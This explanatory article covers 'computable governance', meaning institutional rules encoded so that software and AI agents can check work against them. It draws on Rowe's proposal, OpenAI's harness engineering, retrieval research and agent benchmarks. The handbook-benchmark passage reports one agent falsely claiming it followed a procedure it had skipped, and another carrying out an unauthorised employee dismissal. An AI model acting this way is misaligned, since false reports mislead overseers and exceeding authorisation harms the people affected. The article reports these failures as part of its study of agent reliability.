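# Computable governance: institutional rules that AI agents can check work against

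## What computable governance means and how it differs from computational governance

Computable governance is a way of structuring an institution's rules so that software, including artificial-intelligence (AI) agents, can check a piece of work against them. The institution may be a university, a hospital, a company or a regulator, and the work may be a course plan, a payment or a change to a computer program. The definition doesn't specify who acts on the result. For example, a committee can read the software's findings and vote as it likes. In computational governance, by contrast, software makes or enforces the decision.

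Few people use the term "computable governance" so far. Michael Rowe, who directs teaching and learning in higher education, distinguished it from computational governance in a March 2026 blog post, *Scaling agentic workflows requires an institutional harness, not better oversight*. The post draws the distinction for universities whose staff hand work to AI agents. Because the term is new, most of the evidence on whether checkable rules work comes from older fields: machine-readable law, automated compliance checking, and policy engines, which are programs that permit or refuse requests inside computer systems.

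Rowe gives the example of a nursing course. In the United Kingdom, the Nursing and Midwifery Council sets standards of proficiency that shape what such courses teach and assess. According to Rowe, the council publishes these standards as static PDFs, as other health regulators do, and leaves validation panels and committees to interpret them. A team drafting a module (one unit of a degree course) has to compare it with the standards by hand and then submit it to a panel. Rowe imagines the comparison happening during drafting, so that a lecturer who cut an assessment could learn the same afternoon that one of the standards was no longer covered.

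Suppose a university requires every module to assess each of its learning outcomes at least once, unless an outside body examines that outcome. This is an institutional rule, meaning a requirement, permission or prohibition that an organisation or regulator sets for the people or software acting under it. The officially adopted wording is the source text. An encoded rule restates that text as explicit conditions, exceptions and consequences that software can evaluate. A check compares the facts about one piece of work with one rule and returns a verdict of pass, fail or undetermined, with the reason attached. If the module doesn't assess outcome 4, it fails when no outside body examines that outcome, and the verdict is undetermined when nobody recorded whether one does. The undetermined verdict is easy to leave out, but without it, software must return a pass or fail even when the record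 lacks the facts needed to decide.

An AI agent is a language-model system that carries out multi-step work with tools, under the direction of a person or an organisation. Gabriel Chua, an engineer at OpenAI whom Willison (2026) quotes in *22nd February 2026*, describes an agent as a model plus instructions and tools, inside a runtime that can execute tasks. An agent drafting a module could pass the facts to a rule engine, software that evaluates encoded rules and always gives the same verdict for the same facts. It could also read the source text and form its own judgement.

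### Rowe's definition and his three requirements

Rowe defines computable governance as "governance structured so that it can be computed against". He treats this as a property of the architecture, regardless of who governs.

Rowe's reasons for wanting computable governance concern scale. One person who gives an agent a vague brief gets a poor result and corrects it. When hundreds of staff direct agents, each with different assumptions and with documents not written for agents, the outputs become inconsistent, and each small departure looks defensible when someone makes it. Agents also act in minutes, while university committees, consultation periods and validation panels take weeks. Rowe compares the danger to the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated trading wiped nearly a trillion dollars off share values within minutes although each program was following a sensible strategy. The comparison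 explains the worry but doesn't show that it is justified, and Rowe names no university where this has happened.

He then requires that documents such as module specifications, curriculum frameworks and quality standards be structured so that agents can query them, check them for internal consistency and cross-reference them. An agent could then notice, for example, that the credits in a set of module specifications do not add up to the total in the programme document.

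The institution must also decide in advance what agent-directed work may do without escalation, that is, without passing the decision to a person with authority to make it. According to Rowe, the institution will otherwise discover these limits through failure.

Rowe's remaining requirement is that governance run closer to the agents' speed. He wants people to deliberate when they design the rules, so that they need not do so again at every decision. This is the most demanding requirement for an institution, because the committee has to foresee the cases. Rowe grants that slow procedures exist for good reasons, because they spread judgement across people, catch errors and build a shared understanding. Some of these benefits arise only when a panel is considering a particular module, and it is not obvious how much of them would remain if people deliberated in advance.

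He assigns the work to curriculum teams, quality-assurance leads and programme directors because they, unlike a technology department, have the knowledge that someone has to make explicit.

Rowe makes these arguments on a blog. He does not describe a working system or report a trial, and he calls the idea of encoding a regulator's standards a provocation rather than a proposal.

### The harness

Rowe describes computable governance as the institutional version of a "harness". Software engineers use the word for whatever surrounds an AI model and makes it fit for sustained work, such as instructions, tools, limits and tests. Rowe took the term from Lopopolo's *Harness engineering* (2026), an account of an experiment at OpenAI.

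Lopopolo's team started with an empty code repository in late August 2025 and had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, write every line. Five months later the repository held about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 sets of changes. Three engineers directed the work at first, and later seven. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken about ten times as long, but the post includes no comparison project.

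One of the team's rules is that code within each part of the product may depend on other code only in a fixed order of layers, from data types to the user interface. Custom linters, programs that scan code for rule violations, check the agents' changes against this rule. The team wrote the linters' error messages as repair instructions, so an agent whose change fails is told how to fix it. When written guidance proved too weak, the engineers turned it into a check. They used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code, but later they wrote down what they called golden principles and set background agents to look for departures from them and propose corrections. Lopopolo compares this to garbage collection, in which a running program frees memory it no longer needs.

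That is computable governance on a small scale. Code suits it unusually well because a linter can check directly whether one layer depends on another, whereas nobody can read the suitability of a clinical placement directly from a module specification. Lopopolo warns that the agents' independence depends on this particular repository's structure and tooling, and that others should not expect the same without similar investment.

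Rowe also says that OpenAI defines a harness as the full architecture around agent activity, made up of structured documentation, constraints, feedback loops and garbage collection. Lopopolo's post for OpenAI describes all those practices but gives no such definition. Within a week, Böckeler (2026) observed in *Harness Engineering* that the post uses the word only once. She sorted the practices into three groups of her own: the knowledge that agents receive, architectural constraints, and garbage collection. Rowe's list is close to hers. His mistake does little harm to his argument, but it means that the word he borrowed had no settled meaning.

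Böckeler's main criticism of OpenAI's account applies to universities better than the success story itself does. She notes that everything OpenAI describes serves the code's internal quality and maintainability, but she finds no verification that the product does what it should. Similarly, a nursing module can teach badly even if every outcome has an assessment, the credits add up and the references are in the right format.

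### Two questions

Rowe's two terms make sense once we separate the question of whether software can check a piece of work against the rules from the question of who decides what happens to the work. Each question has two answers, which gives four arrangements.

| | People decide | Software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Software has no explicit rules to check against | A committee reads a regulator's prose and votes on a module | A lender's system refuses a loan because of a score whose formula is secret |
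| Software can check work against explicit rules | A committee reads a list of passed, failed and undetermined checks, then votes | A payment system blocks any payment outside the agreed dates |

Computable governance is the lower row and computational governance the right-hand column. The payment system is both at once.

The payment example in *On the use of smart hybrid contracts to provide flexibility* (Molina-Jimenez and Felizia, 2023) shows most clearly that the two questions are separate. Bob owes Alice 100 by a certain date. Under monitoring, the payment goes through, and the software receives a record of it, works out whether it complied with the contract and stores the verdict in a database for later examination. Under enforcement, the software sits between Bob and the payment. It discards an instruction that arrives outside the agreed window, and if Bob misses the deadline it collects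 the money itself. The rule is the same in both arrangements, but changing the software's position changes who decides.

They add that the software can collect the money only if it holds it in advance, for instance in escrow, or has a link to an account. Otherwise it can only send Bob reminders, and Bob decides whether to pay. Who decides therefore depends partly on what the software can control, and can't be determined from the rule alone.

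Explicit rules do not need a computer. In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Schneider gives the majority vote, in which 51 percent wins, as an example of a mechanism that always produces the same result from the same inputs. A clerk can apply it by hand. The rows of the table separate rules by whether they are mechanical in this sense, and people wrote such rules long before software could run them.

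The loan score and prose share a row in the table only because neither supplies a rule that software can check work against. The score involves more computing than anything else in the table, but an applicant cannot test a draft application against it, because there is no stated condition to meet. Mondaq's *Revisiting the CJEU's ruling on CRA scoring and data retention* describes how SCHUFA, a German credit agency, produces such a score with a proprietary algorithm, which assigns a person to a group with comparable characteristics and predicts similar behaviour. COHUBICOL's *Research Study on Computational Law* distinguishes text-driven, code-driven and data-driven law, which would put prose and statistical scores in different classes.

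### Where the distinction gives way

Suppose a committee has received two hundred lists of automated checks on proposed modules and has never departed from them. Its members formally make the decisions, but it would be odd to insist to a lecturer whose module they had just turned down that they had decided, since the checks seem to determine the outcome in practice.

A version of this problem came before the Court of Justice of the European Union in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a credit agency, computed a score and a bank made the lending decision, so SCHUFA could argue that it had made no decision itself. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing. The court held that producing the score already counts as automated decision-making where the lender draws strongly on it. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling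 on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the court's observation that an insufficient score leads to a refusal "in almost all cases". The court gave more weight to what usually followed the score than to the bank's formal role in granting or refusing the loan.

The case concerned probability scores about individuals, and it does not settle whether a pass-or-fail check on a course document would count. Its approach is still the right one, but a committee's nearly constant agreement with its software does not by itself show that the committee is deferring to it. The checks may simply be good and the committee careful. Telling the two apart would require looking at cases where the check was wrong and seeing whether anyone noticed.

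The surrounding organisation also affects how much the software decides. *Algorithmic governance* (Katzenbach and Ulbricht, 2019) argues that the usual distinction between humans in the loop and out of it does not hold under close study, partly because organisations and social norms, as well as machines, constrain people. If committee members must write a justification when they overrule a check but not when they accept one, the institution has moved some way towards letting software decide, even though the code is unchanged.

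Rowe's own proposal includes computational as well as computable governance. If people deliberate beforehand but take no part in most of the decisions that follow, then software ordinarily applies the limits. An agent that cannot submit a module until every check passes is under computational governance by Rowe's definition. His definition of computable governance describes the rules, so it is compatible with the institution he proposes, in which software settles a great deal. Calling governance "computable" therefore does not guarantee that people stay in charge.

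A defender of Rowe could reply that the people who wrote the rule made the decision and the software only carries it out. This seems right for a submission deadline, but it is much less convincing for a rule that someone had to interpret before encoding it. Whoever encoded the rule chose one of several readings, and the software now applies that reading in every case, even if no committee ever voted on it.

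Language models also make the other axis of the table harder to apply. An agent can already read a PDF of professional standards and give an opinion on whether a draft module meets them. Rowe wants standards in a form that agents can reason against, not merely retrieve, but he does not specify that form. On a loose reading, any document a model can read would count as computable, and the distinction would be meaningless.

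Repeatability is a firmer basis for the distinction. A rule engine returns the same verdict for the same facts, and the verdict can be traced to the condition that produced it. A language model's reading of a paragraph may change with the wording of the request, and the reason it gives may not be what produced the answer. Böckeler has since divided the elements of a harness into computational and inferential ones, apparently according to whether they are deterministic tools or depend on a model's judgement, which gives "computational" yet another sense. Both kinds can be useful, but an institution that relies on them should know which one produced a given verdict.

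Computability also has to be judged rule by rule. A regulator's document may require a stated number of practice hours, which an engine can count, and in the next sentence require "appropriate" supervision. "Appropriate" is an open-textured term, meaning that nobody can settle in advance how it applies in every case. Classifying the whole document as computable or not would hide which requirements need a person's judgment.

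### Other uses of the same words

Anyone who searches for these terms will find writers using them in ways that do not match Rowe's.

The broadest older name is algorithmic governance. Katzenbach and Ulbricht trace it to the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's phrase "code is law", the idea that software regulates behaviour alongside law, markets and social norms. Rouvroy and Berns wrote of "gouvernance algorithmique" in 2009. In 2013 Müller-Birn, Dobusch and Herbsleb were the first to develop the English term as a concept, and the publisher Tim O'Reilly introduced "algorithmic regulation" the same year. Katzenbach and Ulbricht distinguish governance by algorithms from the governance of algorithms. Rowe's computational governance belongs to the first category. *Governing Hyperobjects*, an essay on AI regulation, uses "computational governance" much as Rowe does, for smart contracts (programs,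 usually on a blockchain, that execute automatically when their conditions hold) and similar tools whose rules take effect through the technology itself. "Compute governance", despite its similar name, is a separate subject concerned with control over the hardware that trains and runs AI.

In data management the term is "federated computational governance", and it covers both of Rowe's ideas. *Data Mesh Principles and Logical Architecture* (Dehghani, 2020) proposed it for organisations in which each department publishes its own data instead of having a central team collect it all. Representatives of the departments and of the shared technical platform agree on a small set of global rules, and the platform executes them automatically. In Dehghani's example of a media company, the podcast team decides how to model its audience figures, but the departments decide together how to identify a listener,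 because the same person appears in other departments' data. IEEE's *Data mesh* explains "computational" to mean that the platform is meant to apply encoded policies when someone publishes or queries data, in place of written policies and later audits. NATO has adopted the same principle for its own data sharing and describes computational governance as the use of code to automate compliance processes. In this model, people deliberate and write explicit rules, and software enforces them, as it does in the payment system in the table above.

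Research on multi-agent systems uses "computational governance" to mean something close to what Rowe calls computable governance, and this is the usage most likely to confuse readers. In *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, Singh developed a computational representation of norms for the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a thirty-year, $400 million project in which many institutions share instruments such as underwater vehicles and buoys. No participant has authority over the others, and any of them can break a norm. In one of Singh's scenarios, a researcher tells the press about a severe algae bloom without the permission her agreement requires. She has broken the norm, but the sanctioning process absolves her because she acted to protect public health.

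Singh and Chopra (2020), in *Computational Governance and Violable Contracts for Blockchain Applications*, turned this into an explicit alternative to smart contracts, which are designed to make violation impossible. Their alternative, a "compact", is a formal statement of what each party may expect of another. Software compares the compact with recorded events and reports whether someone has satisfied or violated it, but leaves the parties free to act. In their hospital example, a prohibition is created when a hospital hires a nurse, becomes active when the nurse opens a patient's data, and is violated if the nurse copies the data to anyone outside the patient's care team. The medical system must then investigate within 30 days. The investigators may penalise the nurse, or reward him if the patient was in an emergency and could not give consent.

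This is a worked-out version of the lower left cell of the table, where software checks and people decide, but it uses the name that Rowe reserves for the opposite. Singh and Chopra first describe the prohibition in prose as a ban on sharing data without the patient's consent. Their formal version instead tests for membership of the care team and has no condition about consent. Although they were simplifying for the reader, the example shows how a rule can change unnoticed when it is encoded. Their evidence is a proof-of-concept prototype, which shows that software can evaluate such compacts but not how well they would work in a hospital.

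Rowe's word "computable" has a longer history in contract law. Surden's *Computable Contracts* (2012) describes firms that record obligations as data so that computers can process them. Parties to equity options, for instance, routinely use data records instead of documents in ordinary language. A contract term becomes computable when the parties also supply rules for assessing it and data about their conduct, so that software can check whether they kept their promises. Governments have pursued similar proposals for public rules under the name Rules as Code. *Computing can help fix red tape* recommends publishing machine-readable versions of regulations alongside the legal text, while leaving judgement to people.

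Surden's claims for such contracts are modest. The article's abstract, reproduced in Adams Drafting's *Computable Contracts?*, uses the phrase "prima-facie compliance assessments", meaning first judgments that further facts may overturn. Inari's notes on the article, *Computable contracts (Surden, 2012)*, give its main limit, which is that the method does not suit complex or vague contracts. They also include one of its best examples, a film-streaming contract that restricts viewing to the United States. The parties may agree to let software infer a viewer's location from an internet address, knowing that the inference is imperfect, because it is cheap and accurate enough. A subscriber at home in Chicago whose connection runs through a server abroad would fail that check. Two companies can agree to accept such errors and reflect them in the price, but a lecturer or nurse working under an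 institution's rule has usually had no say in which errors are tolerable.

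## Writing institutional documents so that an agent finds the right rule

An agent cannot check a module against a rule it has not found. Most institutions keep their rules in hundreds of pages of prose. The usual way to find the right text for a language model is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program selects passages and the model answers from them.

*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes an assistant that answers students' questions about policies at MacEwan University in Canada. Software splits the policies into chunks of about 1,500 characters, with an overlap of 100 between neighbours. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists, and a database stores the vectors. When a student asks a question, the software turns it into a vector too and compares it with the stored ones using cosine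 similarity, q·c / (|q||c|), where q is the question vector and c is a chunk vector. The result is 1 when both vectors point the same way. The language model gets the question and the six highest-scoring chunks, and writes an answer from them.

The designers also set the system to drop chunks with a similarity below 0.3, but the lowest score they observed was 0.505, so in practice it retrieves six chunks for every question. It presumably also retrieves six when a student asks about something the policies don't cover, and the model then has to detect that none of them contains an answer.

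### What a passage loses outside its document

Splitting a document does more harm to rules than to most prose, because so much of a rule's meaning depends on other sections. Section 201 of a Danish law on children provides that the state bears the costs of "the impartial consulting function according to section 163". Suppose a parent asks whether the state pays for counselling for families of disabled children. Section 201 contains the answer but doesn't mention families or disability. Section 163 mentions both in describing the service, but doesn't specify who pays. A similarity search will tend to rank section 163 higher.

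*CRAwLeR* (Jalocha and Michelsen, 2026) builds a test from such cases in Danish and Polish statutes. A language model wrote questions that could be matched to the right provision only by following a cross-reference, and the researchers discarded those that an ordinary search could handle. Only 158 of 3,111 Danish candidates and 300 of 4,299 Polish ones remained. Before indexing the statutes, the researchers had a language model add to each chunk of text a short description of its place in the document. Even then, the best set-up put the right provision among its first ten results for only 55 percent of the Danish questions and 59 percent of the Polish ones. The questions were deliberately hard, and about a fifth of those the researchers checked by hand were faulty, so these figures don't show how well search would handle everyday enquiries.

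An accurate description of a rule can still omit its exceptions. A Danish housing provision lets the municipal board allocate vacant homes for the elderly from a waiting list, except as another section provides. The added description covered the waiting list and the order of allocation but omitted the exception, which was the subject of the question.

A search sometimes retrieves text from the wrong document. In *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) searched 362 non-disclosure agreements, which differ in little more than names and dates. Over 95 percent of the retrieved passages came from the wrong agreement. Adding a summary of about 150 characters to the start of every passage roughly halved the error across four collections of contracts and privacy policies. Summaries that legal experts had designed to highlight each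 agreement's distinctive features did no better overall than generic ones. A university's module specifications usually share one template, so they could plausibly cause the same error, although Reuter and colleagues did not test such documents.

### Writing for a paragraph that arrives alone

These remedies all leave the author's text as it is. In May 2026, the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked its authors to change the text instead. Its guide, *Writing UW–Madison Policies So AI Can Understand Them*, assumes that an AI assistant sees only the two to six chunks of a document most relevant to a question. It therefore advises authors to check whether each paragraph would still have the right meaning if read alone, without the title or definitions.

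"These rules apply to all such individuals" fails that test. The guide replaces it with a sentence naming the faculty and academic staff who hold an appointment of at least 50 percent. "Approval is required before proceeding" fails because it doesn't name the approver. The new version requires the department chair to approve the request in writing before the employee begins outside activity. Writers should give each term one definition and use it consistently, since a model may take "department chair", "unit head" and "supervisor" for three different people.

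The guide also recommends stating exclusions in separate sentences. If a policy doesn't cover student conduct, its scope section should say so and name the policy that does. A cross-reference should give both number and title, as in "Section 4 (Exceptions)", because "above" is unclear when a paragraph is read on its own. Dates should be unambiguous, since 9/10/24 means September 10 to an American reader and 9 October to a British one. Rules shouldn't be in footnotes, which the software that loads the documents often strips out. The guide applies the same practices to a travel rule with nested exceptions and to a clause on who may grant exceptions.

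Most of this would help a new member of staff as much as a machine, as UW–Madison points out. But the guide includes no test of whether the rewritten policies produce better answers, and two of its instructions conflict. It warns that a definition three pages away might as well not exist, but also tells authors to define each term once, in one place. If "University Leaders" is defined only once, a model can still receive a paragraph that uses the term without the definition. Repeating the definition in every section would avoid this, but then somebody would have to find and change every copy when it is amended.

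Software can handle this better than authors can. *Think Inside the Chunk* (2026) describes a system for UN Regulation No. 152 that follows the cross-references out from each passage, through at most 50 linked items, so that it retrieves a paragraph together with the annexes it depends on. *Policy Central* (2026), which looks for conflicts and duplicates in a police department's roughly 84 policy documents, uses a language model to restate each requirement as one standalone sentence linked to its source passage, without changing the official wording. The model may overlook a requirement, which would then be missing from that side of the comparison without anyone noticing.

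### Agents that open whole documents

The premise of two to six chunks fits the MacEwan assistant exactly but is less suited to an agent that can search several times, look for exact words and open complete files. Such agents might therefore make the advice obsolete.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated bank with 698 documents on products, policies and procedures. Agents had to deal with a simulated customer and leave the bank's database in the correct state. The models date from late 2025, so the comparison between methods matters more than the absolute scores.

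| What the agent had | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No documents | about 2% on average |
| The entire collection in its prompt | about 12% for the best models |
| A search tool returning ten documents at a time | about 17% on average |
| A command line for searching and opening files | 19% on average |
| Exactly the documents the task required | 32% on average |

Opening files was slightly better than searching, and reading everything at once was worse than either. The bank's documents average only 279 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so a whole document is shorter than many chunks elsewhere. The agents struggled because an average task required about 19 documents whose rules affected one another. In one task, the customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit, but the bank automatically rejects increases while a dispute is pending. Many agents handled the requests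 in the order the customer made them. Rewriting individual paragraphs would not have led them to connect the two rules.

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could follow a single long document. In each of 65 office tasks, the company's files included an expert-written handbook of 20 to 124 pages, and programs checked afterwards whether the agent had done everything the handbook required and nothing it forbade. As of July 2026, the best configuration, Claude Fable 5 at maximum reasoning effort, met every criterion in 36.2 percent of trials. The best score at the benchmark's release a month earlier was about 22 percent, so the figure may soon be out of date. The grading is also strict. Allowing one failed criterion per trial raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 21.9 to roughly 46 percent.

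The failing agents had usually found the handbook, and they quoted it and cited its sections. One handbook forbade sending an insurer a request based on laboratory results more than six months old. The result in the folder was one day past that limit, and its filename included the date. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the request without opening the file and reported that it had strictly followed the procedure. Once agents can open whole documents, the problem shifts from finding the rule toward applying it.

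The Wisconsin advice is still useful, but some of it matters less. "As noted above" does little harm when the agent has the whole page, and the repetition that the guide recommends then adds upkeep for little benefit. Consistent terms may matter more, since an agent that searches for the exact words "department chair" will miss a rule about the "unit head". Agents do search by keyword, and Sen, Kasturi and Lumer (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, found that this generally gave more accurate answers than vector search on 116 questions, though the software around the model strongly affected the scores and the material was conversation logs, not policies. For long documents, *Beyond Top-K* (2026) reports that errors from converting a PDF to text noticeably impair keyword search, which is a practical reason for a regulator not to publish its standards only as PDFs.

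### What wording alone cannot supply

An agent that finds a clear paragraph naming its actors and exceptions still can't tell from the wording whether the paragraph is in force, whether another document overrides it, or which modules it covers.

Time is the easiest of these to get wrong. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) points out that an answer can be faithful to the provision that the search returned and still be wrong about the law, because that version did not apply on the date in question. UW–Madison asks authors to keep a "Last Revision Date" up to date, expecting the AI to use it to decide between conflicting texts. This fails if a committee revises a policy in May with effect from September, because the old version still applies until then. It also fails if a department issues a handbook this year that contradicts a university regulation from 2019, because the handbook is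 newer but has less authority. The institution therefore has to record when each version starts and stops applying and, separately, which bodies' rules prevail over which.

References need a permanent identifier that stays with the provision when the document is renumbered. If they use section numbers and someone inserts a new section 3, a reference to "Section 4 (Exceptions)" will point to the wrong section, or its title will no longer match its number.

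The remaining gap is that an ordinary hyperlink doesn't record how two documents are related. A typed link can record, for example, that a module belongs to a programme, or that the programme must meet a professional standard. If the standard changes, software can follow the links backwards and list every affected module. Rowe describes nursing programmes whose staff keep these connections by hand in spreadsheets, or in their heads, and spend months reassembling them when a programme's approval is due for renewal.

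For the assessment rule from the previous section, an invented record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What an agent can settle with it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | ASSESS-017, whatever its section number | Which provision a reference means |
| In force | From 1 September 2026, no end date | Whether the rule applied on a given day |
| Precedence | Above faculty handbooks, below the regulator's standards | Which text prevails in a conflict |
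| Applies to | Every module that belongs to a degree programme | Whether this module must comply |
| Exception depends on | The register of outcomes that outside bodies examine | Where to look before reporting a failure |

Legislatures have kept records of this sort for years. Diver's *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* describes Akoma Ntoso, a free standard for marking up legal documents in XML, a notation that puts labels around pieces of text. The labels identify each part, heading, section and subsection of an act, whereas an ordinary word-processor file records only that some text is bold or indented. Software can turn the labelled file into a web page with exactly the same binding words, and can pick out the cross-references between provisions. Further data can record when a provision came into force, so that readers can see the law as it stood on a chosen day. The UK's public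 database, legislation.gov.uk, offers most legislation in machine-readable form, and outside programs can request individual provisions from it.

LawMaker, a British drafting program, adds the labels in the background, so drafters can work in ordinary text. Diver considers this kind of labelling the least contentious way of bringing computation into law, because people constantly argue about what a section means but seldom about whether it is one. He makes an exception for labels that give the dates when a provision is in force, because a mistake there could have serious legal consequences.

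Software teams use a much more modest method, a text file that coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code look for in the project they are working on, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) says these files hold guidance, constraints and the project's own policies. It cites research by Lulla and colleagues, who found that AGENTS.md files made agents more efficient without reducing the share of tasks they completed, and that the format was spreading across tens of thousands of projects.

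Such a file avoids the retrieval problem because the agent reads it at the outset rather than relying on a search to find it. This works only while the file is short. A university could not put all its regulations there, but it could list which documents are authoritative, where they are and which prevails if they conflict. The file is still prose, though, and an agent can have it in view without obeying it, as the handbook results show. Lopopolo's team ran into the same limit and had to turn written guidance into automatic checks.

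### Rowe's case for better documents

Rowe gives another reason to put documents in order: people have been working around their errors. An institution changes a policy but not the procedure that refers to it, or a curriculum map falls behind the modules it describes. He calls this accumulated neglect documentation debt. It does limited damage while people read the documents, because a programme leader who sees an assessment that doesn't match current practice will ask a colleague. He argues that an agent will take the outdated specification literally and act on it repeatedly.

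Rowe is right about changes that nobody wrote down. If staff altered an assessment's weighting last term and left the specification alone, nothing in the files will reveal it, however capable the model. But agents won't necessarily miss contradictions between two documents, since a model can compare them when it has both, and *Policy Central* exists to do that. The handbook tests also found nearly the opposite of the failure Rowe fears, in which an agent did not take a clear, current document literally enough. One handbook required written authorisation from either of two named people before anyone began a dismissal. A different person, a vice-president, emailed an order to dismiss an employee, and GPT-5.5 carried it out in every trial that Panavas and colleagues examined. In one of those trials, it had searched for the authorisation and found none.

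Rowe claims that a modest model working with well-structured documents can outperform a more capable one working with poor ones, because most of the reasoning is already built into the structure and the model only has to follow it. If so, a university would do better to spend money on its documents than on the most expensive model. Rowe bases the claim on his own experience. He labelled his notes on meetings and projects with their types and relationships, and an agent could then compile progress reports from them in minutes. He doesn't describe a comparison with a stronger model working on unlabelled notes.

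A controlled test would give a weaker and a stronger model the same rules written in two forms. Shi and colleagues' bank experiment is similar, but it varies which documents the agent has rather than how they are written. In that experiment, having the right documents made up for a small difference in ability but not for a large one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 33.8 percent of tasks when given exactly the right documents, while the larger Claude Opus 4.5 completed 24.7 percent when it had to search for them. But GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off completed only 15.7 percent even with the right documents, while the same model with high reasoning effort completed 25.5 percent by searching.

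The test by Jalocha and Michelsen offers firmer support, but only for search. They tested two embedding models, each with a good and a poor set of chunk descriptions. On the Polish statutes, the smaller embedding model with good descriptions found the right provision in its first ten results 59 percent of the time, against 42 percent for the stronger model with poor descriptions. The Danish results were similar. However, a much larger language model wrote the good descriptions than wrote the poor ones, so the approach still needed a capable model to prepare the documents. An institution might still find that worthwhile, since it prepares the documents once and searches them every day.

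The handbook results count against the other half of Rowe's claim, that a modest model can follow explicit instructions. All the models used the same handbooks, which had numbered sections, definitions and templates but no typed links. At default settings, Claude Fable 5 passed 34.2 percent of trials and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 7.7 percent.

Rowe concedes that better models may one day handle messy documents. He would still want the structure, because it lets a person trace which records an agent used and check whether they were the right ones. That is the better reason for a university to structure its documents, and it applies however capable the model is.

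## Breaking a written rule into conditions, exceptions and consequences

Recording a rule's dates, precedence and scope helps software find the rule that applies, but the requirement itself is still a sentence. Somebody has to break that sentence into its conditions, exceptions and consequences before software can check work against it.

In *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), the political scientists Crawford and Ostrom set out a way to break a rule into parts. They wanted to compare the arrangements that groups of people live by, and weren't writing for computers. Their grammar sorts statements by which of five parts they contain: whom the statement binds, whether it requires, permits or forbids something, the act itself, the conditions, and the consequence of a breach. A later version, described in *The Institutional Grammar* (Siddiki, Brady and Frantz, 2023), adds the object of the act.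 The table shows one of that book's examples, a rule for owners of wastewater treatment plants, beside a travel rule that UW–Madison's writing guide uses as an illustration for policy writers.

| Part | Wastewater rule | Travel rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Owners of existing treatment plants | Employees who travel internationally on university business |
| Required, permitted or forbidden | Required ("shall") | Required ("must") |
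| Act and object | Submit an operations and maintenance plan to the Department | Register the trip in the travel system |
| Conditions | Within one year of the rules taking effect, unless the plant has an exception | Before departure, unless the trip is to Canada or Mexico for less than 72 hours or the dean has granted a written exception |
| Consequence of breach | The Department suspends the plant's licence | None stated |

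Crawford and Ostrom would call the travel rule a norm because it has no consequence, and they reserve the word "rule" for statements with all five parts. Employees still have to comply, but software that finds an unregistered trip has no instructions about what happens next, and a programmer shouldn't invent a consequence, such as blocking the reimbursement. The consequence in the wastewater rule is itself a rule, with its own actor and act, so the Department can breach it too.

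Conditions are harder to sort than they look in the table. Siddiki and colleagues separate activation conditions, which determine when a statement applies, from execution constraints, which limit how or when someone must act. They label the one-year limit an activation condition but elsewhere label a limit of 20 business days an execution constraint. They also label the wastewater exception one way in their list of parts and the other way in their annotated copy of the same sentence. These inconsistencies probably do little harm in a study that counts how many rules bind whom, but in software they change whether an owner is found in breach. If the one-year limit is an activation condition, the duty no longer applies to an owner who waits thirteen months, whereas if it is a deadline, that owner has been in breach since the year ended.

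### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Requiring an act is the same as forbidding its omission, so an encoder can write obligations and prohibitions in one form. Permissions are different because nobody can breach one by not using it. They affect a check mainly when they cancel an obligation or prohibition that would otherwise apply.

The word "may" can mislead an encoder. When a policy provides that a dean may grant an exception, the dean's letter can release a traveller from the obligation to register. If the encoder records only that the dean is permitted to write letters, the encoded rule will still require the traveller to register.

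*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) gives building regulations, leases and carbon budgets as examples of familiar documents that consist of such statements, and notes that the building industry doesn't treat them computationally. The closest it comes is checking a building's design automatically, once, before construction. Ghoroghi argues that agents making decisions every day need continuous checks on their behaviour. An encoded obligation therefore needs a time attached. For example, an employee who hasn't yet entered next month's trip in the travel system hasn't broken the travel rule, because they can still register it.

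### Rules that define a status

Some rules don't direct anyone to do anything. Siddiki and colleagues call these statements constitutive, and call those that direct conduct regulative. Their example of a constitutive statement defines "effluent" as water that flows out of a treatment process. Nobody can breach this definition, but an error in it would make checks against every conduct rule that depends on it unreliable.

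Software can't distinguish rules that order an act from rules that give something a status by looking for "shall" or "must". In one of the regulations that Siddiki and colleagues analyse, a confirmed survey map "shall be binding" on a department for five years, which gives the map a status but doesn't order an act. Likewise, the British Nationality Act says that certain people born in the United Kingdom "shall be" British citizens, which gives them a status.

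Most institutional rules both direct conduct and depend on definitions. The travel rule directs conduct, but nobody can apply it without knowing who counts as an employee and what counts as university business. Whoever encodes the rule has to supply these definitions as separate rules or have a person decide each time.

### Rules that hold unless something defeats them

A conclusion drawn from an institutional rule may no longer hold when more facts are added. For example, if an employee is flying to Paris for work, we conclude that she must register the trip. If we then learn that the dean has exempted her in writing, we withdraw that conclusion. Logicians call such reasoning defeasible, or nonmonotonic. In ordinary deduction, by contrast, a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more are added.

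Default logic is one way to formalise rules with exceptions. Each default has the form a : b / c, meaning that if a holds, and b is consistent with everything known, we may conclude c. For the travel rule, a is "an employee is travelling internationally on university business", b is "no exception applies" and c is "the employee must register the trip". Prioritised default logic extends this by ranking the defaults, to make clear which one prevails when two conflict.

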